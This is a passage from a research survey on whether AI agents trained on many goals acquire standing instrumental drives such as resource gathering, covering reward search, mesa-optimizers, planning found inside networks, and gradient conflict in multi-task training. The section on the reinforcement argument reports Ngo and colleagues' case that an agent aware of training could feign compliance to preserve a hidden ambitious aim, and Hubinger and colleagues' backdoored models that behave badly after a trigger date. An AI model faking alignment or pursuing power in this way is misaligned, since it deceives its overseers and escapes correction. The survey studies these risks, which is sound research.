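r* = the r that maximises E_environments[ F(lifetime of an agent that learns from r) ]
```

The candidate reward functions include one that rewards success directly, so the best candidate must do at least as well as that. The best candidate can do better if the agent is a limited learner.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this with water, which was useful to their agent only as a means to eating. The agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners differed between environments. The researchers measured its success by the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not count towards this score, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that did better than rewarding food alone also penalised thirst.

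The best results came from a small penalty for thirst, with rewards about 0.04 lower when the agent was thirsty than when it was not, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some reward functions favored not being thirsty so heavily that the agent drank far more and ate less. A small reward for the means helped the agent learn, but a large one displaced the goal, as it did for Marklund and colleagues' agent, which stayed at the instrumental goal forever.

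In another experiment, Singh and colleagues put food in closed boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalised the agent slightly less for opening a box than for being in its other hungry states. The agent therefore opened boxes for half its life without getting any food, and was ready to eat when the food arrived. During that first half, it had what would count here as a standing drive to open boxes, which selection had favoured because it later led to food.

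The largest effect came from rewarding exploration. A simulated bird had to find worms that appeared at the end of one of three corridors and were visible only when the bird reached them. When only eating earned a reward, the bird got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. Moving at random, it ate about 60. With the best reward function, which gave much more weight to actions the bird had not tried recently than to eating, it ate about 409.

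These results depend on a search outside the agent, which selects rewards by how well agents perform over their whole lifetimes. Ordinary goal-conditioned training has no such search, because the designer fixes the reward and training changes only the policy. The closest parallel may be an agent like AdA, which continues to learn within an episode after its parameters are fixed. Training selects the parameters that control this later learning. It could select ones that make the agent treat exploration or tools as worthwhile in themselves, but nobody has shown that it does.

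### A searched reward and a shortcut

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) is a more recent test that used a modern learning algorithm and small puzzle worlds with keys, doors and boxes. The reward functions could give reward for four general kinds of event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing something. Each event relieved a need, much as drinking relieves thirst. The reward was the resulting fall in w · h², where h is the level of the need and w is its weight.

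Two search methods each tried 120 reward functions on a pair of training tasks. The selected function gave the agent about 0.16 for its first pickup in an episode, 0.24 for its first drop and 0.10 for the first door or box it opened. Repeating these actions earned nothing more, so the reward made each one a limited goal that the agent could satisfy early in the episode.

Metoyer next tested the reward on a task not used in the search. Agents with the searched reward averaged a 46% success rate over training, compared with 0.4% for agents rewarded only for the task. By the end, 4 of the 20 agents with the searched reward had solved the task reliably, and none of the agents rewarded only for the task had. Rewarding common means can therefore help with a new goal that needs them. A hand-written reward did better, with all 20 agents solving the task. It rewarded only exploring, picking up a key,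 and opening the locked door. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the searched reward was often used up on another door along the way.

The searched reward also had a serious weakness. Metoyer retrained agents on one of the original tasks with an extra action that relieved all four needs at once, so they could collect the full 0.64 without touching a key. Average success fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% achieved by agents with only the task reward (though these used different random seeds). By the end, the agents used the extra action on 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen among the seven actions at random, so they were not using it compulsively. The action may have lowered success by removing the reward for handling keys and doors, so that the agents never learned to solve the task.

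### The reinforcement argument

Ngo and colleagues argue that varied training could reinforce the goal of acquiring resources, even without an outer search. Their main assumption is that, other things being equal, training is more likely to instil a goal the more consistently it goes together with reward. They add that such goals would later resemble those on Bostrom's list because whatever helps with many tasks in training will probably help with many tasks in use, for much the same reasons.

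The correlation does not have to be perfect, because an agent could learn to value resources and add narrow exceptions for cases where they don't help. Ngo and colleagues also think that networks may favour goals with fewer restrictions, because such goals are simpler to represent. For example, "gather wood" is simpler than "gather wood unless it is useless for the goal". If so, an agent in a new environment might keep the general rule and lose the exceptions.

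They describe another process that would work even if resources were useless in training. Suppose an agent has an ambitious, long-term aim and understands that it is in training. It has a reason to behave as its trainers want, because people are then more likely to deploy it widely and training is less likely to change its aim. This behaviour earns reward, which strengthens whatever led to it, including the aim. An agent with the same aim but a short outlook would pursue it at once, earn less reward, and change under training. Training could thus preserve goals that make power useful, whatever their content.

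When an agent receives its goal as an input, however, obeying that input goes together with reward even more consistently than gathering wood does, because wood helps with 80% of goals and obedience helps with all of them. By Ngo and colleagues' own assumption, training should therefore favour obedience over gathering wood. Obedience is also simple, since "do what the goal requires" covers the hut and the hill without exceptions. Their example of a language model that learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French supports this reply.

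A means also cannot replace the goal in this kind of training. In CoinRun, an agent that cared only about the end of the level still got every coin, but an agent that cared only about wood would fill its pack and never build the hut. The key-collecting agent came closer to succeeding by pursuing only its proxy, because any chest in its path opened automatically. A drive to gather wood could survive only alongside the ability to follow commands, and reward would act against the drive whenever it interfered with following them.

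The same reply partly answers the argument about ambitious agents. An agent that follows commands because it has learned to follow commands earns as much reward as one that does so to protect a hidden aim, so reward does not favour the second over the first. The hidden aim must therefore arise in some other way before training can preserve it. Ngo and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and others as evidence that it can then persist. Hubinger and others trained language models to behave well until a certain date and badly after it. This behaviour often survived safety training in the largest models, but the researchers had put it there deliberately.

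The reply assumes that the agent can tell what its goal requires. Singh and colleagues quote a result by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that an agent who fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would do strictly better by valuing only the final outcome, while one with less understanding can benefit from valuing steps on the way. By this reasoning, more capable agents should have less need to value wood, and their remaining drives should concern things whose usefulness is hard to judge in advance. An agent can easily tell whether it needs wood for a hut, but it often can't know whether a task will need information, spare money or access to an account, and it usually loses very little by taking them every time.

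## One planner with a replaceable goal

An agent that obeys a thousand commands may have learned a separate routine for each, or it may have learned one planner that takes the command as an input and works out what to do. Such a planner could use the agent's knowledge of wood for any goal that required it, but would not need that knowledge when the goal is to stand on a hill. A single planner would therefore explain how an agent could use the same competence across goals without having a standing drive. There are theoretical arguments for and against expecting training to produce such a planner, and researchers have started looking for them inside trained agents.

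### Why varied goals might favour a planner

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) asks when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for good actions. The paper measures search in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training can use its bits of search to tune the agent's behaviour for each task in advance, or to build a planner that does x bits of search whenever a task comes up.

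Let P be the number of bits that training supplies, N the number of tasks, and f(x) the cost of building the planner. If every task needs a completely different policy, the tuning has to be divided N ways, and each task gets a total of

```
(P − f(x)) / N + x
```

bits. The planner's contribution, x, does not shrink as N grows, because the planner can devote all of its searching to the current task. Suppose that P is 1,000 and that building the planner costs x² bits. With ten tasks, the best division has the planner supply 5 of the 102.5 bits that each task gets. With fifty tasks, it supplies 25 of 32.5. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

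The case for leaving work to a planner is much weaker for convergent means. If eight of ten goals need wood, any tuning that improves wood gathering helps with all eight. Training might therefore produce a planner for the parts of a task that vary and a fixed habit for the parts that most tasks share.

Training may also produce a planner because it tends to favour simpler networks, and a planner can be a compressed form of a long list of instructions. Writing down the route through a maze with 1,000 two-way forks takes 1,000 bits, and writing down the routes through a hundred such mazes takes 100,000, but a program that can solve any maze stays the same length. Hubinger and colleagues think even training on one long maze could produce a planner for all mazes, if the preference for short programs were strong enough.

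A mesa-optimizer's search could be fixed to one goal, such as filling its pack with wood. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022) gives a reason to expect a replaceable goal instead. It defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan. Efficient planning usually breaks a large problem into smaller ones. For example, finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A planner that accepts any destination can use the same procedure for both, so even an agent with one final goal could benefit from a planner whose goal can be replaced.

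Wentworth suggests that developers might be able to align such an agent by finding that place and writing in the goal they want, an idea called retargeting the search. They would need to replace only the outermost goal, because the planner has to keep setting its own subgoals. An agent with a general planner could still have a standing drive, because the planner can pursue many different goals. For example, the planner of an agent that builds huts must accept "get wood" as a subgoal. If another part of the network made "get wood" the outermost goal too often, the planner would competently pursue wood even when the agent didn't need it.

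### The cost of searching

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov disputes the argument from simplicity. A program's length doesn't determine how long it takes to run. One of the shortest programs for sorting a pack of cards shuffles them until they happen to be in order. Human programmers often prefer short programs to save their own time, but a neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each decision. Vendrov's example is a network with at most 50 consecutive steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each. Comparing plans uses computation that the network could have used to run a better policy directly, so Vendrov thinks training may well produce a loose bundle of heuristics instead of a search.

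Vendrov also argues that common training methods favour small parameter values, which differs from favouring short descriptions. He adds, in the comments on Wentworth's post, that if most of a large network's parameters were free to vary, as the compactness argument suggests, engineers should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. But they had managed a factor of about two before performance fell sharply. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that having half the parameters free would already be a lot, and that the two kinds of simplicity might be roughly equivalent.

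The disagreement is partly about what counts as search. Vendrov meant a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. Wentworth thinks people rarely plan that way. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might start with the tightest constraint, a free slot in their calendar, and only then pick a shop near wherever they will be. This rules out most plans without considering them individually. Vendrov agreed that people evaluate few possibilities directly, but called this kind of reasoning "not very search-like". He became substantially more inclined to expect inner search because of a different argument of Wentworth's, that there are general-purpose methods for generating heuristics, but he still rejected the compactness argument.

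Even before this exchange, Vendrov had conceded that training might favour search in environments with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as random mazes. He also thought that reusing one procedure for every subproblem would suit recurrent networks better than the transformers behind most language models, because recurrent networks apply the same parameters repeatedly. A language model that writes out its reasoning partly avoids this limit, because it processes what it has written using the same parameters again.

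### Heuristics for the environment

Wentworth's other claim is that useful heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. One way to find a heuristic is to solve an easier version of the problem. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest way to any target is a straight line, so a planner can start by exploring the squares with the shortest straight-line distance to the target. If the target is six squares east and eight squares north, a step north leaves a distance of 9.2 and a step east leaves 9.4, so the planner should try north first. It can use the same calculation for any other target.

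This heuristic works well for road trips to most destinations, but it works badly in a maze whose paths keep doubling back and doesn't help with moderating an online debate. Wentworth attributes this pattern to constraints that stay the same when the goal changes, including the laws of physics and limits on time and money. Because of instrumental convergence, the same few constraints limit many different plans, and planners keep meeting the same subproblems. Storing their solutions speeds up planning for a wide range of goals.

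On this view, an agent in the simulated forest would know about convergent means such as wood without wanting them. It would store where to find trees, how to chop them, and perhaps a rule to think about its wood supply early. It would use this knowledge when planning a hut and ignore it when planning a walk to the hill.

Stored knowledge could still cause unneeded gathering if the planner stopped searching too soon. Suppose it first considers plans that involve wood and accepts the first plan that reaches the goal. When told to stand on the hill, it might accept "gather wood, then walk to the hill". If the planner also rejects plans with unnecessary downsides, the agent would behave like Agent B, which gathers unneeded wood only when doing so has no downside. Some search methods avoid this mistake. For example, A*, a standard pathfinding method, always returns the shortest route as long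 as its heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance. But we can't assume that a search learned by a neural network has a similar guarantee.

An experimenter could test this explanation by giving the agent more time to plan. If the unneeded gathering came from stopping the search too soon, it should become less common. If the agent treated wood as valuable in itself, more planning would give it no reason to gather less.

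### A world model inside the policy

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent capable of pursuing enough different goals must share some knowledge across those goals. They consider an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent can observe everything and reach any state from any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to reach the kitchen at some point and then turn on the dishwasher.

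Suppose that, for every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. Then for n > 1, the agent's policy alone is enough to calculate an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

```
|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)) )
```

Doing this for every action and every pair of states gives a world model, which predicts what will happen after any action. If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for n = 101 and 0.007 for n = 10,001. A much less competent agent, with δ = 0.5, can still encode a fairly accurate model, with an error of at most 0.092 for n = 101.

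The proof has the agent choose between two predictions. Suppose one swing of an axe yields a log with an unknown probability. The experimenter tells the agent either to step left and then get at most r logs in ten swings, or to step right and then get more than r. An optimal agent picks the more likely outcome. If the true probability is 0.7, there is a 35% chance of getting at most six logs and a 62% chance of getting at most seven, so the agent steps right when r is 6 and left when r is 7. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more swings narrow the range. An agent that sometimes chooses badly may switch at a different value of r, so the error depends on δ.

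Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The theorem did not apply to these agents because they failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models still had a low average error. The error fell as agents learned to handle longer goals. By contrast, the paper proves that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal at all such goals while its policy reveals nothing about the environment's transition probabilities.

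*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see everything. For the random case, the proof requires δ to be below one half. The paper also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough for the theorem to hold.

The theorem shows that the rules of the environment can be recovered from a known goal and the agent's behaviour. It does not establish whether these agents want the same things. Knowing that a swing yields a log 70% of the time does not give an agent a reason to want logs. If the subgoals had no deadline, an agent could stop to collect unneeded wood between them and still satisfy the theorem's condition, and an experimenter could recover the same world model from it.

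Under this condition, if an agent could certainly achieve one of the goals but would fail if it gathered wood, it can gather wood in at most a fraction δ of attempts. If gathering wood does no harm, the agent could do it every time.

Richens and colleagues also note that their theorem proves that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether agents plan.

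### Planning in Sokoban

Some of the best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a recurrent network called DRC, which learns the game from rewards without a built-in model of its rules. The network does several rounds of computation before each move.

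In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from this network's internal activity how the agent would later step onto each square and which way it would push a box off that square. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had already determined much of what the agent would do. The predicted moves formed connected routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving.

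They then changed the network's activity so that it represented a short route as unused and the start of a longer route as part of the plan. The agent took the longer route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer changed. Similar changes to the routes of boxes worked in 56% to 81% of levels. With random changes of about the same size, the average success rate was at most 34%. The agent was therefore using these plans to choose its moves.

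Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network's plans predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes paced in cycles at the start of a level, and showed that training encouraged this. The pacing did nothing useful on the board, but it gave the agent extra computation for planning. An experimenter who sees an agent do something apparently pointless should check for a hidden benefit of this kind before calling the behavior a standing drive.

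*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains much of how the planner works. Parts of the network called path channels store the direction in which a box or the agent should move from each square. Connections between these channels extend a path a few squares at a time. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and removes the last few moves, so that another path can take its place. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels.

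The agent's internal objective differed slightly from its reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each step, but the strength of a planned path did not reflect its length. The agent usually took shorter paths because they connected to their targets first, and the researchers could use this to make it take a longer one. They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer.

Training on reward alone can therefore produce a planner, but this planner always has the same kind of goal. It reads the positions of the boxes and targets from the board, and nobody trained it to take any other instruction. Sokoban also favours search, by Vendrov's reasoning, because the game has few shortcuts and the network is recurrent. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan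 in a generic environment.

### Replacing a goal from the inside

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to change where an agent was going. The agent was one of those that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes, predictions based on three measurements of distance were right 82% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese.

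The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. If a planner compared whole routes, its choice should depend mainly on the number of steps. The agent may simply have been reacting to the sight of nearby cheese, though a planner that relied heavily on straight-line distance as a heuristic could show the same pattern.

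Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at one point in the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. By changing just one of 32,768 activations, they could often send the agent to a different part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any of their changes. The agent therefore had a partly replaceable target, but also other tendencies that the change did not override.

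*Searching for Goals* looked for something more general in Craftax, the simplified Minecraft-like game in which agents gather resources, fight monsters and make tools. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for 1 billion steps with rewards for a list of achievements. Linear probes could predict which goal the agent seemed to be pursuing, but probes given only the agent's observations did just as well. Using the probes to push the network's activity towards another goal did not make the agent pursue it.

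Changing the agent's parameters worked much better. The author trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to its parameters. The author then transplanted the parameters that had changed most, between 500 and 50,000 out of 5 million, into the original agent. This made it perform as well as the copy under the new reward. The same method produced agents that crafted torches or built bridges across water.

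The author thinks that changing so few parameters strengthens reflexes the agent already had, rather than writing a new goal into a planner. For example, a set of connections that makes the agent attack when it sees a cow could become strong enough to override its other habits. Each new goal seemed to have its own set of parameters, and the author found no common set that could redirect the agent towards an arbitrary goal. The author leaves open whether the transplanted parameters represent goals.

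The probe results also don't settle whether the agent represents its goal internally. In Craftax, an agent's surroundings and inventory often make its next goal obvious, so a probe given only the observations can do well either way. The failed attempts to steer the agent are better evidence against an explicit goal, but the author might have missed one stored in another form.

A harder test would require the redirected agent to combine familiar steps in an unfamiliar order. Crafting torches takes several steps, but the original agent had probably practised most of them for its normal achievements. Success at a new combination would be better evidence of planning than an increase in cow hunting.

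Above all, this agent never received a goal as an input. It was always rewarded for the same list of achievements, so training put little pressure on it to develop a planner that accepts different goals. The study shows that a capable agent can gather resources without an obvious planner of that kind, but it doesn't show what training on many explicit goals would produce.

### Agents that receive a goal

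Some of these questions are easier to study in an agent that receives its goal as an input, because experimenters can change the goal and keep everything else the same. But behaviour alone may not settle them. For example, the XLand agents that coped well with a change of goal partway through an episode could have had one planner, or a large collection of reflexes that depended on the current goal.

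More recent studies have found representations of goals inside other kinds of networks. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a six-layer transformer on recordings of goal-directed behaviour that did not label the goals. Probes could predict the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy early in the network and about 50% around the middle. After longer training, their accuracy fell again close to the output. Learning to represent subgoals without labels is a step towards the recursive planner that Wentworth describes. However, a network can represent a subgoal to predict someone else's behaviour without pursuing that subgoal.

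Language-model agents can also represent the goal they have been given. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model navigating a grid towards a target. From the model's internal activity, the researchers could decode plans several actions long and a rough map that included the positions of the model and the target. The model's actions were broadly consistent with what they decoded. After the model reasoned in text, its internal activity contained less about the map and more about the next action. This supports the idea that language models represent a goal and use it, but the grid task did not require the model to collect anything on the way.

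A more basic limitation of probes is that failing to find a representation of "get wood" would not prove that an agent had no drive to get it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that several different mechanisms, even within one agent, can produce behaviour directed at the same goal, and that part of what makes something a goal may lie in the environment. Most of this research also still uses simple settings. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes the existing work on language-model agents as limited to toy environments or static tasks.

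Even so, experimenters could use these methods to look for a standing drive in a goal-conditioned agent. They could train a probe to detect plans to gather wood, using episodes in which the goal requires wood, and then apply it when the agent has to walk past trees to the hill. If the agent's planner uses wood only as a means, the plan to gather it should rarely appear on the way to the hill. If the plan appears and then fades before the agent acts, the planner may be generating it by habit and then discarding it. If the agent gathers wood without the plan appearing at all, a reflex outside the planner is a more likely cause, and changing the planner's goal might not stop it.

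## Interference between goals during training

A single planner would have to learn to serve every goal through the same parameters, and a change that helps an agent with one goal can make it worse at another. Such interference does not by itself show that training produces separate skills rather than a general planner. A shared planner could have interference while it is still learning to use its goal input, and separate skills with nothing in common could avoid it completely.

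### Gradient conflict

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps. Each goal has its own gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how quickly performance on that goal would improve if the parameter increased.

Suppose two parameters control whether the forest agent gathers wood. The parameter a is a general inclination to gather it, and b adjusts that inclination to the goal. The agent's score for gathering wood is

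```
a + k·b   when the goal is to build a hut
a − k·b   when the goal is to stand on the hill
```

where k is how strongly information about the goal reaches this part of the network. Training should raise the score for the hut and lower it for the hill, where stopping for wood wastes time. With k = 0.5, the gradient is therefore (1, 0.5) for the hut and (−1, 0.5) for the hill.

The inner product of two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching entries, here 1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.75. A negative inner product is called a gradient conflict, and it means that a small step along one gradient worsens performance on the other goal. Dividing the inner product by the product of the gradients' lengths gives their cosine similarity, here −0.6. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and is 0 when the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles).

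A conflict doesn't always do harm. If the two goals are equally common, training follows the sum of the gradients, (0, 1). This leaves a unchanged and raises b, which helps with both goals. But if 80% of episodes are about huts, the weighted sum is (0.6, 0.5). This step changes performance on the hill by 0.6 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.35 per unit, so the agent becomes more inclined to gather wood it doesn't need. Later training would partly undo this, because the hut's gradient shrinks once the agent reliably gathers wood for huts.

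### Negative transfer

Negative transfer is worse performance on a task caused by training on other tasks as well. *FairBranch* (2023) measures it as the accuracy on that task of a network trained on all the tasks minus the accuracy of a network trained on that task alone, so a result below zero indicates negative transfer.

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, report the scores needed for this comparison. They used reinforcement learning to train a version of Qwen3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on four kinds of task:

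| Domain | Before training | Trained on this domain only | Trained on all four | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 43.2 | 66.8 | 64.8 | −2.0 |
| Code | 29.6 | 52.7 | 48.6 | −4.1 |
| Question answering | 60.6 | 63.3 | 62.1 | −1.2 |
| Creative writing | 82.4 | 86.2 | 87.0 | +0.7 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Comparing joint training with specialist training can also hide how much tasks help each other. Training on code alone raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 59.6, so the two domains evidently share something, even though scores in both were slightly lower under joint training than under specialist training.

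*ForkMerge* (2023) found that gradient conflict, an obvious possible cause of negative transfer, was not strongly correlated with it. Negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed. Conflict can also help, since it may keep a network from overfitting.

### PCGrad and simple averaging

The best-known method for removing conflicts comes from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. They argued that conflict does serious damage when two other conditions hold. One task's gradient must be much larger than the other's, and the gradients must change quickly along the step, so that the step helps the dominant task less than expected and hurts the other task more. Their algorithm, PCGrad, edits the gradients before each step:

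1. Compute a separate gradient for every task.
2. Take one task's gradient, g_i, and compare it with the gradients of the other tasks in random order.
3. If its inner product with another gradient, g_j, is negative, remove the part that points against g_j:

```
g_i ← g_i − (g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) · g_j
```

4. Repeat this for every task, add up the edited gradients, and update the network.

In the example with 80% huts, the weighted gradients are (0.8, 0.4) and (−0.2, 0.1). PCGrad turns them into (0.32, 0.64) and (−0.08, 0.16), which sum to (0.24, 0.80). A step in this direction improves performance on both goals, by 0.64 per unit for the hut and 0.16 for the hill.

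Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as reaching for a point or pressing a button. Their agent learned all the tasks in a set of ten and about 70% of those in a set of fifty, while an ordinary shared policy learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set. Agents trained separately on each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more samples for the set of ten and 15 million more for the set of fifty.

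Much of this advantage disappeared when Kurin, De Palma and colleagues improved the ordinary method in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022). They stored more past experience, discouraged large parameter values in the policy, and normalised the rewards differently. Adding up the losses (the errors that training minimises) then did about as well as PCGrad on both sets. A run on fifty tasks took about 15 hours, compared with more than a week for PCGrad.

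Kurin and colleagues also proved that PCGrad is equivalent to reweighting the tasks at every step. In the forest example, it multiplies the hut's gradient by 1.15 and the hill's by 3.4, so a designer could have produced the same step by giving the hill more weight. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues likewise found no benefit from specialised methods in large experiments on language and vision.

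The best way to reduce interference between tasks in robotics is not settled. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) found that resolving conflicts consistently improved performance, but *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) reports that enlarging a simple network worked better on Meta-World than using multi-task architectures. Some interference may therefore come more from having too few parameters than from incompatibility between the tasks.

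### Imbalance and conflict in language models

Most recent studies of language models use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, applied GRPO to three models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. One training mixture combined programming, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, and the other three mathematics datasets. They sampled every task equally often, but in the first mixture the squared length of the gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In the second, the squared length for basic arithmetic reached 33 times that for harder mathematics, which makes its gradient about 5.7 times as long.

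The tasks with the largest gradients did not improve the most. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, programming had the largest gradients but among the smallest gains, and arithmetic improved little after the early part of training. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with large gradients more often, this model's average score fell from 62.0 to 60.5 on the first mixture and from 69.7 to 66.0 on the second. They could not explain the differences in gradient size between tasks by reward, prompt length or any other statistic they checked.

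A goal's influence on training thus depends on both the size of its gradients and its frequency in p(g). Goals that don't need wood could make up 20% of episodes but have far less than 20% of the influence on the agent's parameters.

Some goals may have no influence on training. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that a prompt produces no gradient when all its answers earn the same reward, and that this happens much more often for some tasks than others. They adjusted the task weights during training and made sure the batches reflected those weights. Accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO.

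Suppose the forest agent always reaches the hill in time, with or without wood, and speed doesn't affect its reward. The hill goal then produces no gradient, so nothing opposes the hut goal's gradient of (1, 0.5). A step along that gradient raises the score for gathering wood on the way to the hill by 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 per unit. A standing drive like Agent B's could therefore grow without any gradient conflict.

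Conflict can also affect only some parts of a network. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and general chat. The gradients for the two often conflicted, but the frequency and strength of the conflict varied between modules, such as the attention layers, which move information between words. Even when mathematics made up 90% of the data, a model trained on both did not match one trained only on mathematics.

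Their remedy applies PCGrad to each module separately, so that a conflict in one module does not change the update in another:

| Average score | Ordinary mixing | PCGrad on the whole network | PCGrad on each module |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, two domains | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, two domains | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama, three domains | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

With two domains, nearly all the improvement came from using PCGrad, and little came from treating modules separately. Treating them separately mattered more when the researchers added a third domain, instruction following. These gains seem to contradict Kurin and colleagues, though reweighting the tasks might also explain part of them.

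### Why reinforcement learning interferes less

Two papers from the summer of 2026 found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written answers, causes more interference between tasks than reinforcement learning does.

In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a Llama model on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, using either imitation or reinforcement learning. They then merged pairs of copies by combining their parameter changes. With a merging method that resolves disagreements about the direction of a change, the imitation-trained models lost an average of 19% of their performance, while those trained by reinforcement learning lost 7.1%. The gap was much smaller with plain averaging, which led to losses of 22% and 17%.

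Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and code. When they trained it on one domain after another, supervised fine-tuning lowered its scores by an average of 23.1%, while reinforcement learning raised them by 24.9%. When they mixed the domains, supervised fine-tuning raised scores by 7.4% and reinforcement learning by 12.6%. The two methods therefore differed much more when the domains were trained in sequence, but agents with many goals are usually trained on them together.

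Zhu and colleagues trace the difference to the size and direction of the parameter changes. Reinforcement learning changed about 20% of the parameters by more than 0.00001, compared with 93% for supervised fine-tuning, and its total change was over 200 times smaller. The changes for different tasks were also almost orthogonal, with cosines of around 0.00001, which is about what one would expect for random directions in 1.5 billion dimensions.

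Part of their explanation comes from how GRPO compares answers. Let S_k be the direction that makes answer k more likely, and let A_k be the answer's advantage, which is positive if it scored above the group's average. For a group of G answers, the update is

```
(1/G) · Σ_k A_k · S_k,   where Σ_k A_k = 0
```

Because the advantages sum to zero, any component that all the directions share cancels out. Suppose a correct answer has the direction (10, 1) and an advantage of 1, while a wrong answer has the direction (10, −1) and an advantage of −1. The update is half of (10, 1) − (10, −1), or (0, 1). Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answer would follow (10, 1), including the large first component, which is unrelated to correctness. If other tasks have a similar large component, their fine-tuning updates will overlap.

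The model also writes its own answers in reinforcement learning, so training does not have to move it towards another writer's style. Ren and colleagues tested this by having a model imitate its own correct answers. For mathematics, the parameter change was 6.50 with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 2.36 with this self-imitation, and 0.78 with reinforcement learning. They also attribute the smaller change under reinforcement learning to learning from wrong answers as well as right ones, and to updates that shrink as the model's answers become consistently correct.

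Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected inner product between two tasks' gradients cannot exceed a limit set by how much S_k varies within a group. That variation is small, so the inner product is too, but this may only mean that the updates are small. They argue that the updates are nearly orthogonal because differences between independently sampled answers rarely line up in such a large space. However, the reward determines which differences training strengthens, so two tasks that need the same change could still produce aligned updates. The proposed mechanism therefore does not rule out shared circuits.

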